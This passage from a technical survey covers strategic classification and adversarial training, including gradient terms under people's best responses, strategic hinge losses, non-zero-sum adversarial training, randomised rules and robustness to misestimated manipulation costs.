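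| Classes described by suitable formulas are learnable | Strategic to robust | Yes, with robust ERM | Both losses add only "there exists" and "not" |
| Explicit bounds for polynomial formulas | Strategic to robust | Yes, if the formulas have no quantifiers | Adding "not" introduces no new quantifier |

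## Training when the reply is not the worst case

Adversarial training holds each altered input fixed while it adjusts the classifier. In his 2024 tutorial, Rosenfeld suggested using this procedure for strategic classification, with people's best responses in place of attacks, and noted that nobody had yet done so. Holding the input fixed is justified when an attacker chooses it to maximise the learner's loss, but this justification does not carry over to applicants, who maximise something else.

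### Why the attack can stay fixed during a gradient step

Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters, z for the input that someone presents in reply, and L(θ, z) for the learner's loss. A small change in θ affects the loss in two ways. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, write the total as

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂z)·(dz/dθ).

The first term is the direct effect of the new parameters on the same input. The second is the indirect effect that arises because the person changes their reply. Adversarial training computes only the first.

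Adversarial training can leave out the indirect term because the attacker has already made L as high as possible. If the attack lies inside the reachable set, L is at a peak there and ∂L/∂z is zero. If it lies on the edge, L may still rise outside the set, but the attacker cannot reach those points, and the edge does not move when θ changes. L is still at a peak along the edge, so in either case shifting the attack slightly has no first-order effect on the loss.

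Danskin's theorem makes this precise, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses it to justify adversarial training. The theorem requires the reachable set to be compact (closed and bounded, for a set of feature vectors) and the loss to be differentiable in θ for every z, with a derivative that is continuous in θ and z together. If a single z maximises the loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the direct term at that z. If several attacks tie, the worst-case loss changes in any direction of θ at the highest rate among the tied attacks.

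Madry and colleagues concluded that training could use any one of the attacks tied for the highest loss, because a step against its gradient would lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample.

When several attacks tie for the worst case, a gradient step computed from only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the loss is δu + v, where the learner sets u and v and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 2. At u = v = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0. If the attacker chooses δ = 2, the gradient is (2, 1), and a step of size t against it leads to u = −2t and v = −t. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the loss rises to 2t − t = t, however small the step. Lowering v alone would have reduced the loss for every δ. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial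 Robustness* (2024) explains that the best direction depends on all the tied attacks.

Latorre and colleagues developed a method that takes this into account. Early in training on CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster than PGD training. But PGD training did better on networks that combine two common components, ReLU units and batch normalisation, and the researchers say current theory cannot explain why.

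Real networks also violate the theorem's other conditions. A ReLU has no derivative at its kink, although Madry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands there. When PGD finds only the worst attack in a neighbourhood, the gradient is correct for attacks in that neighbourhood, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an attack much weaker than the worst one overall can mislead the learner.

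### When the person wants something else

The indirect term matters in a small example with one parameter. The learner's loss is

L = −θz + θ²/2.

A person starts at z = 1 and maximises θz − 2(z − 1)², where 2(z − 1)² is the cost of moving. The best response is z = 1 + θ/4.

A learner that holds z fixed minimises its loss by setting θ = z. If it starts at θ = 0 and keeps retraining on the latest reply, it moves to 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and settles at 4/3 with a loss of −0.89. The direct term, θ − z, is zero there, but the indirect term, −θ/4, is −1/3, so raising θ would lower the loss. Substituting the person's reply into L gives −θ + θ²/4, which is lowest at θ = 2, with a loss of −1. Retraining would move θ away from 2, because the person replies with 1.5 and the learner then sets θ = 1.5.

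If an attacker maximises L minus the same cost, its reply is z = 1 − θ/4, and retraining settles at θ = 0.8. This is also the optimum for a learner that minimises the same quantity, the loss minus the attacker's cost. A learner that minimised the loss alone would choose θ = 2/3, for a loss of −0.33 instead of −0.32. In the usual attacks on images, the two objectives are the same because every change within the norm ball has zero cost.

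The theorem requires the two sides to share an objective, but they need not be opponents. The first person's reply minimises L plus the cost of moving. If the learner's objective also included that cost, its optimum would be 4/3, which is where retraining converges.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this difference for any model that influences the data it will later face. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would bring about. In the example, 4/3 is stable and 2 is optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality cannot be refuted with the data it brings about. The lender's cut-off of 630 in the earlier example is stable in this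 sense, while 650 is optimal.

Repeated retraining, including in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), aims for a stable model. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that a stable model can be far from optimal. If the cost of moving for the person in the example is only 1.25(z − 1)², retraining settles at θ = 5/3 with a loss of −1.39, but the optimum is θ = 5 with a loss of −2.5. If the cost is 0.75(z − 1)², the loss after the person's reply has no minimum, even though L is convex in θ for every fixed z. Miller and colleagues identify conditions on the loss and on people's responses that rule out such cases.

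In most work on performative prediction, the learner has no model of how people respond and must estimate the effect from what it observes. Strategic classification assumes that the learner knows the cost function, so the learner can in principle calculate the indirect term.

### Replies that jump at the boundary

The reply in the example changes smoothly with θ, but a best response to a classifier does not. Suppose a future defaulter has a credit score of 590 and can add up to 50 points. As the lender raises its cut-off from 590 to 640, the applicant's reply rises with it. Once the cut-off passes 640, the reply drops back to 590 and the lender rejects the applicant. The lender wants to reach this jump, but the reply has no derivative there.

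The jump cannot be predicted from the gradient either. Suppose the lender applies a smooth loss to z minus the cut-off. This difference stays at 0 while the applicant follows the cut-off. Raising the cut-off by one point lowers the difference by 1 through the direct term and raises it by 1 through the indirect term, so the full gradient for this applicant is zero until the jump.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, make the reply smooth. In their model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1. When they calculate the reply, they replace this sudden change with the curve

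σ(s) = ½√((s/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((s/τ − 1)² + 1),

where s is the classifier's score. A small τ gives a steep curve close to the original jump, and a larger τ gives a more gradual one. The curve is the sum of a convex and a concave function. A standard procedure can therefore find a locally optimal reply by solving a series of concave problems, and existing software can differentiate the solution with respect to the classifier's parameters. The reply becomes one more layer in the model, and ordinary gradient training then includes the indirect term.

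They tested the method on the review-spam data that Hardt and colleagues had used. Accuracy was 81 per cent when nobody manipulated, and about 54 per cent when people gamed a classifier trained without accounting for manipulation. The new method restored it to about 80 per cent when a quadratic cost had at least a fifth of the weight in the cost function. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues, which assumes a linear cost, reached about 69 per cent when the cost was nearly linear and quickly fell to 50 per cent as the quadratic part grew. The data were real but the responses were simulated, and even in the test they were smoothed, with τ = 0.2 instead of the 1 used in training.

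The method requires a score that is linear in the features people can change, but a neural network can still process the others. Levanon and Rosenfeld predicted bankruptcies by using a recurrent network to process a firm's history, and assumed that the firm could alter only its latest figures. Their classifier was about 15 points more accurate than one that did not account for manipulation.

### A hinge loss for people who move

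In 2022, Levanon and Rosenfeld proposed a loss for training linear classifiers without calculating replies. It adapts the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − y(w·x)}, where the label y is 1 or −1. The hinge loss penalises errors and correct decisions too close to the boundary, so it favours classifiers with a wide gap, or margin, between the classes. Such classifiers tend to work well on new data.

The obvious adaptation, replacing x with the person's best response, gives a margin of zero to every classifier that causes anyone to move, because everyone who moves stops exactly at the boundary. The learner then has no reason to prefer a classifier that separates people's original features widely over one that barely separates them.

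The strategic hinge loss instead measures how far a person's original features are from the point where their final outcome would change. With an ℓ2 cost and a budget of 2, it is

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + 2s‖w‖)},

where s is the label the person prefers. For applicants who want acceptance, s is 1. For an attacker, s is −y, and the loss becomes max{0, 1 − y(w·x) + 2‖w‖}.

The gradient of w·x + 2s‖w‖ with respect to w is x + 2s·w/‖w‖, the point a person would reach by using the whole budget to move in their preferred direction. Minimising the strategic hinge is therefore the same as training on people who move as far as they can, with their positions held fixed at each step. Danskin's theorem allows this even for applicants, because it covers minima as well as maxima. A defaulter who seeks the highest score within reach maximises the hinge loss, while a creditworthy applicant who does so minimises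 it. In this case, the troublesome indirect term arises because people stop as soon as they are accepted, not because they want acceptance. Rosenfeld lists among the practical differences between the two fields that attackers usually use their full budget, while strategic users move only if they need to and no further than necessary.

The loss for attackers is convex in w, so gradient descent does not get stuck at a poor local minimum. The loss for creditworthy applicants is harder to minimise because its 2‖w‖ term has a minus sign, which makes the loss non-convex. If everyone wants acceptance, the learner can avoid the non-convex loss by minimising the ordinary hinge loss and then shifting the cut-off, as in the earlier examples. When people prefer different labels, the problem can be NP-hard.

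In experiments on synthetic data, the strategic hinge reached high accuracy with fewer examples than the naive version. In a harder setting, the naive version never reached the best accuracy. Levanon and Rosenfeld also prove a bound on the true error that is the same for strategic and adversarial users in the worst case.

### Non-linear classifiers

When the boundary is curved, people move in different directions and there is usually no formula for the reply. Geary and colleagues restate the person's problem as finding the lowest-cost point that is accepted and costs less than 2. Their algorithm adds a weighted penalty for violating each condition, then adjusts the point to reduce the sum of cost and penalties while increasing the weight on any condition the point violates. If the final point is rejected or its cost is too high, the person does not move.

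Every move this search reports is one that a best-responding person could make, though it can miss some. Of two methods with this property, the one that finds more successful moves is therefore closer to the true best response. Geary and colleagues compared their search with an older gradient method that maximises the classifier's raw score minus the cost. Against a linear classifier with a quadratic cost, the older method moves everyone the same distance, however far they are from the boundary. Against small neural networks trained without regard to manipulation, the new search found more successful moves on eight of nine datasets. On data about bank customers, it found them for 12.8 per cent of people, compared with 0.4 per cent for the older method.

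Geary and colleagues calculate the indirect term using the implicit function theorem. An optimal reply satisfies certain equations, and differentiating these shows how the reply changes with θ. They could then train networks with and without the indirect term, using the same search for replies. The table gives the accuracy after manipulation, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Direct term only | Both terms |
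|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 80.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Default of credit card | 81.6 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Employee | 74.9 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR Analytics | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Mobile c36 | 62.2 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water Quality | 60.1 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

Adding the indirect term improved results on seven of the nine datasets by 0.1 to 4.2 points, but worsened them by 21.5 points on Mobile c36. Geary and colleagues write that the full gradient "consistently" outperformed the alternatives, which is too strong, since among the four training methods they tried, it was best on six datasets, tied for best on one and behind on two. The replies used in testing were approximate, so real people might find moves that the test missed.

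The evidence supports including the indirect term by default but not relying on it, because an exact gradient formula does not guarantee a good classifier when the replies are approximate and the loss has many local minima.

### When attacker and defender need different losses

Adversarial training has a related problem. The attacker and the learner both replace the 0-1 loss with a smooth surrogate, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution works for the learner but not for the attacker.

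A suitably scaled surrogate loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so a learner that makes the surrogate small also makes errors rare. An attacker who maximises the surrogate needs a high value to imply an error, but it does not. Suppose a network chooses among ten classes and an attacker can produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one wrong class gets 0.09 and the other eight get 0.10 each. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51. Only the second is an error, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first.

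Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. This difference is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and it is smooth enough for gradient methods if the attacker tries each wrong class separately. The learner still minimises the cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

The training algorithm still holds the attack fixed during the learner's step. Since the attack no longer maximises the learner's loss, Danskin's theorem does not cover this step, and an indirect term can remain in the gradient, as it does with strategic applicants. The problem disappears when there are only two classes, because cross-entropy then rises whenever the difference in scores does, so the same attack maximises both.

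As a test of robustness, the new attack came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, with far fewer steps. In training, it nearly eliminated robust overfitting. Accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 46.7 per cent at its best to 39.9 per cent by the end with standard PGD training, but only from 45.7 to 45.4 per cent with the new method. This suggests that the choice of surrogate causes much of the decline, at least for the one network design tested. Peak robustness was about the same under both methods.

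Theorists disagree about whether another surrogate could suit both sides. Robey and colleagues cite two papers which claim that, for linear classifiers, no convex surrogate guarantees that minimising it also minimises the robust 0-1 loss. They also cite a third paper that challenges this claim.

### Who moves first

Rosenfeld calls the order of play a crucial modelling choice. In the earlier one-parameter example, the person and the learner both gain when θz is high, but the person also incurs a penalty for moving. The result depends on who commits first.

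| Who commits first | θ | z | Learner's loss | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.89 | 1.56 |
| The learner | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| The person | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The learner and the person both do better if either one commits first than if neither does, and each prefers the other to commit first. When neither commits, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's.

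In the version with an attacker, the order of moves makes no difference if the learner minimizes, and the attacker maximizes, the loss minus the attacker's cost. That quantity is convex in θ and concave in z, and every order leads to θ = z = 0.8. In any zero-sum game with an equilibrium, the first mover loses nothing by committing. A learner who finds an equilibrium against an attacker therefore has a classifier that is also optimal when the attacker sees it before acting. Against strategic applicants, an equilibrium classifier may not be optimal when the applicants see it before acting.

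Even in a zero-sum game, alternating between attacking and refitting may not find the equilibrium. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues study a linear classifier that the learner refits completely after each attack. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 for positives and −0.1 for negatives, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and 0.2, and the refitted classifier gives it a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the original averages to 0.4 and −0.4, and the next classifier gives the feature a positive or zero weight again. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never settles.

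The game has an equilibrium. The attacker shifts each feature it can reverse just enough to make the feature's average zero for both classes, and the learner gives that feature no weight. All equilibria have the same classifier, which uses only features that the attacker cannot reverse. The learner can find this classifier by putting the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimising the result. In an experiment on synthetic data, alternating between attacker and learner produced a classifier that labelled every unaltered input correctly but was always vulnerable to attack.

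This failure does not contradict Danskin's theorem, which concerns small steps. In the one-parameter example, suppose the attacker's penalty for moving is only 0.25(z − 1)², so the reply is z = 1 − 2θ. Starting from θ = 0, complete refitting gives 1, −1, 3, −5, with ever larger swings. Small gradient steps, with the attack recalculated at each step, converge to 1/3, the optimum for the shared objective. Practical adversarial training takes such steps, so the result of Balcan and colleagues shows what can go wrong if the learner adapts too far to one set of attacks.

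### When a random classifier helps

A learner can sometimes do better by choosing its classifier at random after the inputs have changed. Against an attacker, this helps when the classifiers have different weak points. Suppose every input should be accepted and H contains two rules. The first wrongly rejects only point a, the second wrongly rejects only point b, and the attacker can move every input to either point. Each rule alone has a robust error of 1. If the learner picks one of the rules with a fair coin after the attacker has moved, the attacker succeeds only half the time.

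Without the coin toss, this game has no equilibrium, because the attacker wants to target the rule the learner has chosen, while the learner wants to avoid the targeted rule. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Pinot and colleagues that no equilibrium exists when classifier and attacker are both deterministic. That result assumes that the attacker changes an input only if this changes the decision. Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium depends on an attacker who also makes changes that don't affect the decision.

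A random classifier can help with strategic applicants because moving has a cost, as in the earlier example with two cut-offs. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which scores run from 1 to 100 and everyone at 50 or above is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, each extra point costs 1/3, and people move only if the gain exceeds the cost. A cut-off of 52 makes no errors, but qualified people incur a cost of 2/3 to reach it from 50 and 1/3 from 51.

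Suppose the learner instead accepts people at 49 with probability 1/3, people at 50 with probability 2/3 and everyone from 51 up. An extra point raises the chance of acceptance by at most 1/3, which is no more than the point costs, so nobody moves. If there is one person at each score, the expected number of errors is 2/3, while under the cut-off of 52 qualified people bear a total cost of 1. The random rule is better by Braverman and Garg's measure of efficiency, which is accuracy minus the costs that qualified people bear. They prove that for costs of this kind, the most efficient random rule always gives nobody a reason to move. In other examples, a random rule is also more accurate than any deterministic one.

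The learner has to keep its promise, however. Once nobody has moved, it could avoid all errors by switching to a cut-off of 50. Braverman and Garg prove that the learner has this incentive to switch whenever a random rule is more accurate than every deterministic one. The coin toss against an attacker does not have this problem, because if the attacker also chooses between a and b by a fair coin toss, both rules are equally good and the learner gains nothing by abandoning its own toss.

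Random decisions may also be unacceptable for loans or college places, since the law may require equal treatment of applicants with identical features. Braverman and Garg suggest using noisier information instead. If the learner sees only a noisy version of each person's score, even a fixed cut-off accepts people with a probability that rises gradually with their true score. In some of their examples, this makes the learner more accurate than exact scores would, and it can also equalise accuracy between groups with different costs. An institution may find it easier to commit to noisier information than to a lottery, because it can limit in advance what it collects, whereas a lottery requires it to ignore information it already has.

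## Mistakes about what manipulators can do

A lender rarely knows exactly how many points applicants can add to their scores, so it has to guess. Against an attacker, a guess that is too high still gives a valid guarantee, because the robust loss is a maximum over the reachable set and shrinking that set cannot raise the maximum. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 40 points therefore also withstands every change of up to 20, although preparing for 40 may have reduced its accuracy.

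The strategic loss behaves this way only on negatives. On positives it is a minimum over the reachable set, so it can rise when that set shrinks. For example, a creditworthy applicant who cannot move as far as the lender expected may not get the loan. In the earlier example with a negative at 0 and a positive at 1, the positive must move 0.5 to reach a cut-off of 1.5, and the negative must move 1.5. The cut-off classifies both correctly if the budget is at least 0.5 but less than 1.5. With a budget of 0.4 it rejects both people, and with a budget of 1.5 it accepts both. If the true budget is 1, a learner that assumes a budget of 2 and publishes a cut-off of 2.5 makes as many errors as one that assumes nobody moves and publishes 0.5.

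Lechner and Urner's loss, which counts a creditworthy applicant's forced move as an error, does not have this problem. Adding an arrow to the manipulation graph can raise that loss but never lower it, so a guarantee for an overestimated graph also holds for the true one. The drawback is the weaker benchmark described earlier.

### How much a small error can cost

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that any error in the assumed cost, however small, is harmful on some population. In their model, the cost of a move increases with its norm, and a matrix sets the cost of moving in each direction. For any two different matrices, they construct a population on which each cost has an error-free linear classifier. But every classifier that is error-free under the first cost rejects all the positives under the second, and every classifier that is error-free under the second accepts all the negatives under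 the first. If nearly everyone is negative, accepting all the negatives gives an error rate close to 100 per cent.

Suppose the lender's future defaulters all score 599.8 and its creditworthy applicants all score 600.2. If applicants can add 50 points but the lender thinks they can add 49, it publishes a cut-off of 649, and the defaulters reach 649.8 and get loans. If they can add 49 but the lender thinks they can add 50, it publishes 650, and the creditworthy applicants reach only 649.2 and are refused. The proof works the same way, by choosing the population after the error in the cost is known and placing the two classes closer together than the resulting error in how far people can move.

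Lechner and Urner's distance between manipulation graphs helps show when such an error matters. It is the largest share of the population, for any rule in H, that the rule rejects at their starting points but that can reach an accepted point under only one of the two graphs. Lechner and Urner prove that a rule's loss under the true graph is at most twice its loss under the assumed graph plus this distance. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because a person's loss differs between the graphs only if that person can move to acceptance under one but not the other. For the same reason, the strategic error under the true graph exceeds that under the assumed graph by at most the distance.

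With threshold rules, a reach of 49 points and a reach of 50 points lead to different outcomes only for applicants in a band one point wide. The distance is therefore the largest share of applicants in any such band. If scores are spread evenly from 400 to 800, the distance is 0.25 per cent. In the population built to defeat the lender, everyone is in the same band, so the distance is 100 per cent.

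Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also give an exact formula for two normally distributed classes of equal size. In the earlier example, the classes have means of −2 and 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a reach of 1. A lender that knows the reach has an error of 2.3 per cent. A small mistake does little harm here, since being wrong by 0.5 in either direction raises the error to 3.7 per cent. Being wrong by 1 raises it to 8.0 per cent, and assuming a reach of 3 raises it to 25 per cent.

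A small mistake about costs can still cause a large mistake about reach, because people can move furthest where moving costs least. Suppose acceptance is worth 1. If a point costs 0.02 and the lender assumes 0.021, it underestimates the reach by about 2 points. If a point costs 0.002 and the lender assumes 0.003, the same error in the cost makes it underestimate the reach by 167 points. In calculations with many features, some of which cost much less to change than others, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld found that the added error climbed towards 50 per cent as the number of features grew, even though the classes would have been almost perfectly separable without manipulation.

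### Preparing for a set of costs

A lender that could try out several rules might learn the costs from people's responses. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld are interested in cases where it gets only one attempt, as with a financial regulation or a vaccination programme during an epidemic. They have the learner specify a set C of plausible costs and solve

min over w of max { R_c(w) : c in C },

where R_c(w) is the average strategic hinge loss of a linear classifier with weights w when people's cost is c. The adversary in this problem chooses the cost but not the moves. Once it has chosen, everyone still wants to be accepted and the creditworthy applicants still help the lender by moving.

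This adversary is much weaker than one who controls the inputs. The table compares the lowest error that a cut-off can guarantee against each, for the two normal classes.

| What the lender assumes | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| Everyone seeks acceptance and can add exactly 1 | 2.3% |
| Everyone seeks acceptance and has the same reach, somewhere from 0.5 to 1.5 | 3.7% |
| Everyone seeks acceptance, but each person's reach may be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 | 6.7% |
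| An attacker can move anyone by up to 1.5 in either direction | 30.9% |

In the third case, the worst possibility is that all the defaulters have a reach of 1.5 and all the creditworthy applicants have a reach of 0.5. The lender can correct for the average reach of 1 by raising its cut-off. The remaining error equals the robust error against an attacker who can move scores by 0.5 in either direction. The predictable part of people's reach therefore only shifts the cut-off, while the unpredictable part has the same effect as an attack. In the second case, the adversary must choose one reach for both classes, so it cannot hurt the lender on both at once.

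Worst-case reasoning over costs also makes overestimation safe again, in the sense that a guarantee for a set of costs covers every smaller set. The learner can therefore include a cost it is unsure about. But if the plausible budgets in the two-person example span a range of 1 or more, no single cut-off works for all of them, and the learner may misclassify one of the two people.

To solve the min-max problem, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use the fact that a cost affects the strategic hinge loss only through one number, the most that people can add to their score w·x. For a fixed classifier, their algorithm finds the possible value of this number that gives the highest loss. It sorts the n training examples by the value at which each person's loss becomes positive or falls to zero, then checks these values in order. This takes time proportional to nd + n·log n for d features. Checking only the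 smallest and largest possible values would be enough, because each person's hinge loss is a convex function of this number and a sum of convex functions is highest at an end of its range.

The learner then holds the worst cost fixed and takes a gradient step. Danskin's theorem justifies this because the adversary choosing the cost, unlike the applicants, maximises the learner's loss. The hinge loss on positives is not convex in w, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty proportional to how much applicants can raise their scores. The problem is convex when the weight on this penalty is at least the share of positives in the population. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty would have to be far larger to make the problem convex if some features were very easy to change.

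After T steps on n examples, the worst-case strategic error is at most the lowest achievable worst-case hinge loss plus terms of order 1/√T and 1/√n. Halving these terms takes four times as many steps and examples. A second algorithm, for samples too large to process at every step, keeps a list of candidate costs and gives more weight to those that produce high losses. It converges at the same rate up to logarithmic factors. Both guarantees use the hinge loss as their benchmark, which can be well above the lowest possible error. Neither covers costs outside C, where Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually.

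Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from Knightian uncertainty, where they are not. The min-max approach assumes Knightian uncertainty, since it puts no probabilities on the costs in C. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies this kind of uncertainty, also called ambiguity, in strategic classification more generally. The set C may also depend on the learner's earlier decisions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm that chooses classifiers in two stages. The firm knows the cost in the first stage, but in the second it knows only a set of possible costs, which depends on its first-stage decision.

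### Learning who can move where

A learner that can watch people move may be able to find the manipulation graph. Cohen and colleagues give the learner a finite list of |G| candidate graphs, one of which is correct, each with at most k arrows leaving any point. For each person in the training phase, the learner sees the original features x and publishes a rule that accepts every point except x. The person then moves to a randomly chosen reachable point, which reveals one arrow.

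Cohen and colleagues consider every pair of a graph and a rule that fits the observed moves and labels, and choose the pair whose graph gives the people in the sample the fewest available moves. They minimize the moves because a graph can contain every observed arrow and still have too many others, and a learner using it would predict moves that creditworthy people cannot make.

A graph that often lacks true arrows is unlikely to fit the data, because each missing arrow had at least a 1/k chance of being the one the person revealed. The true graph also fits, so the chosen graph has no more arrows in the sample than the true one. Its false arrows therefore can't outnumber the true arrows it leaves out, and it leaves out few.

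This takes on the order of k·log|G|/ε more examples than learning with a known graph. Some dependence on log|G| is unavoidable, even for a class of VC dimension 1 and graphs with one arrow per point. If no graph on the list is exactly right, the guarantee allows the learner's error to be k times that of the best pair of graph and rule. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a learner can avoid the factor of k.

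In online learning, the effect of not knowing the graph again depends on when the learner sees each person's original features. If it sees them before publishing a rule and sees the person's move afterwards, not knowing the graph adds only about log|G| errors. If it sees both only afterwards, there are cases with n graphs and n rules in which every deterministic learner can be forced to make n − 1 errors.

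The training phase would be hard to carry out, since a lender would have to publish a separate rule for each applicant and promise a loan for any change. Lechner and Urner instead assume that the learner sees the whole reachable set of each person in a sample, perhaps from a survey. The learner can then estimate the distance between the true graph and each candidate without knowing who repaid, even if the true graph is not one of the candidates. It needs a sample of order (D + log(1/δ))/ε² people, where D is the VC dimension of the disagreements that the candidate graphs and the rules in H can produce.

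Researchers in adversarial robustness also consider unknown reachable sets. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) mentions one that is hard to describe, the set of images that a person could not tell apart from the original. It studies learners that have access to the set in some form other than a description.

### People who do not best-respond

A lender that knows every cost may still be wrong about what people will do. Under perfect best response, everyone who moves stops exactly at the cut-off, but real populations don't behave this way. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proposes a model called noisy response, in which each person's target is off by a random amount. Some people then fall short of the cut-off and others overshoot it, so the population's response changes smoothly as the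 lender moves the cut-off.

For the same limit on what people spend, the best cut-off is always less strict under noisy response than under perfect best response. In simulations, more noise lowered it further. The usual model, which assumes perfect best response, therefore gives the strictest cut-off, and a lender that relies on it will demand too much of creditworthy applicants if they respond noisily. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a learner can estimate the amount of noise from data about individuals.

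People may also misunderstand the rule. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study applicants who get the weights of a linear classifier wrong. Suppose a lender accepts when 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ is at least 60, but applicants believe the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and changes have an ℓ2 cost. Three applicants who can afford the moves they have in mind would then behave as follows:

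| Starting features | True score | Score the applicant believes | Features after moving | True score after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 50 | 50 | (61.5, 57.7) | 60.4 |
| (40, 70) | 49 | 52 | (49.2, 76.2) | 57.3 |
| (70, 40) | 61 | 58 | (72.3, 41.5) | 63.1 |

The first applicant gets the loan but does slightly more than necessary. The second makes an effort and is still rejected, and the third would have been accepted without changing anything. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such confusion can hurt the lender as well as help, even though confused people are worse at gaming. It hurts if many qualified people fall short like the second applicant while unqualified people overshoot. In their user study, people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger when there were more features or the weights were more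 unequal.

A robust guarantee holds despite all these mistakes, as long as people stay within their reachable sets. But a low strategic error on creditworthy people depends on those people finding a point the classifier accepts, which they may fail to do.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, to predict applicants' moves. In its model, people weigh losses more heavily than gains, overrate small chances and judge outcomes against a rough idea of where they stand. A lender that assumes applicants are rational can make two kinds of mistake. Over-defence means raising the cut-off against moves that nobody makes, which rejects qualified people who stay put. Under-defence means failing to prepare for people who move further than a rational person would. With a linear classifier, moving too far does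 not change the decision for someone who would have reached the cut-off anyway, so under-defence matters only if people whom the lender expected to give up reach the cut-off.

When Lv and colleagues simulated biased applicants on six datasets, classifiers trained for rational ones lost between 5 and 9 points of accuracy. Their method did 9 to 13 points better than those classifiers on the same biased applicants. This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated applicants followed the same theory as the method.

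They also tested the method on moves that people made in the experiments of Ebrahimi and colleagues:

| Task | Accuracy, rational model | Accuracy, prospect theory | Error in predicted moves, rational model | Error in predicted moves, prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job hiring | 68.4% | 79.8% | 0.297 | 0.148 |
| Medical treatment | 71.9% | 78.3% | 0.267 | 0.181 |

The last two columns give the average distance between the features people chose and those the model predicted. These results are more informative than the simulations, although some of the gain may come from the four behavioural parameters that Lv and colleagues could fit to people's moves. The participants had been told what each change would cost, so uncertainty about costs does not explain why they departed from the rational prediction. But this was an experiment, and applicants with a real loan at stake may be more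 careful or get advice.

### Features that are worth changing

If changing a feature really improves the outcome, a lender may not need to know the budget, as long as the budget is large enough. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* considers outcomes that depend on such causal features and on something the lender cannot observe.

Suppose the causal feature is savings, measured in months of loan payments. Applicants with at least 12 months of savings always repay, and those with less than 4 always default. In between, repayment depends on whether their family would help, which the lender does not know. If the lender requires 12 months and applicants can add at least 8, everyone who starts with 4 or more either already has 12 or saves enough to reach it, and then repays. Applicants who start with less than 4 either reach 12 and become creditworthy,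 or give up, stay below 4 and default as predicted. The lender makes no errors, even if applicants can add far more than 8 months.

The general theorem gives a causal classifier with zero error for every budget above some finite threshold, under these conditions:

- The causal features and the unobserved factor fully determine the outcome.
- The score behind the outcome is continuous in the causal features, and raising a given feature never helps some people and harms others.
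- From any point where the outcome is uncertain, a change of limited size is enough to guarantee a good outcome, whatever the unobserved factor is.
- The cost of a change is its length in some ℓp norm.

This guarantee covers every budget above the one the learner prepared for, whereas a robust guarantee covers every budget below it. Errors therefore arise when the learner overestimates what people can do. If applicants could add only 5 months of savings, someone with 6 months and a helpful family would stay at 6, and the lender would wrongly reject them. A rule that also rewarded a non-causal feature would lose the protection against large budgets, because people could use their effort to gain acceptance without becoming more likely to repay.

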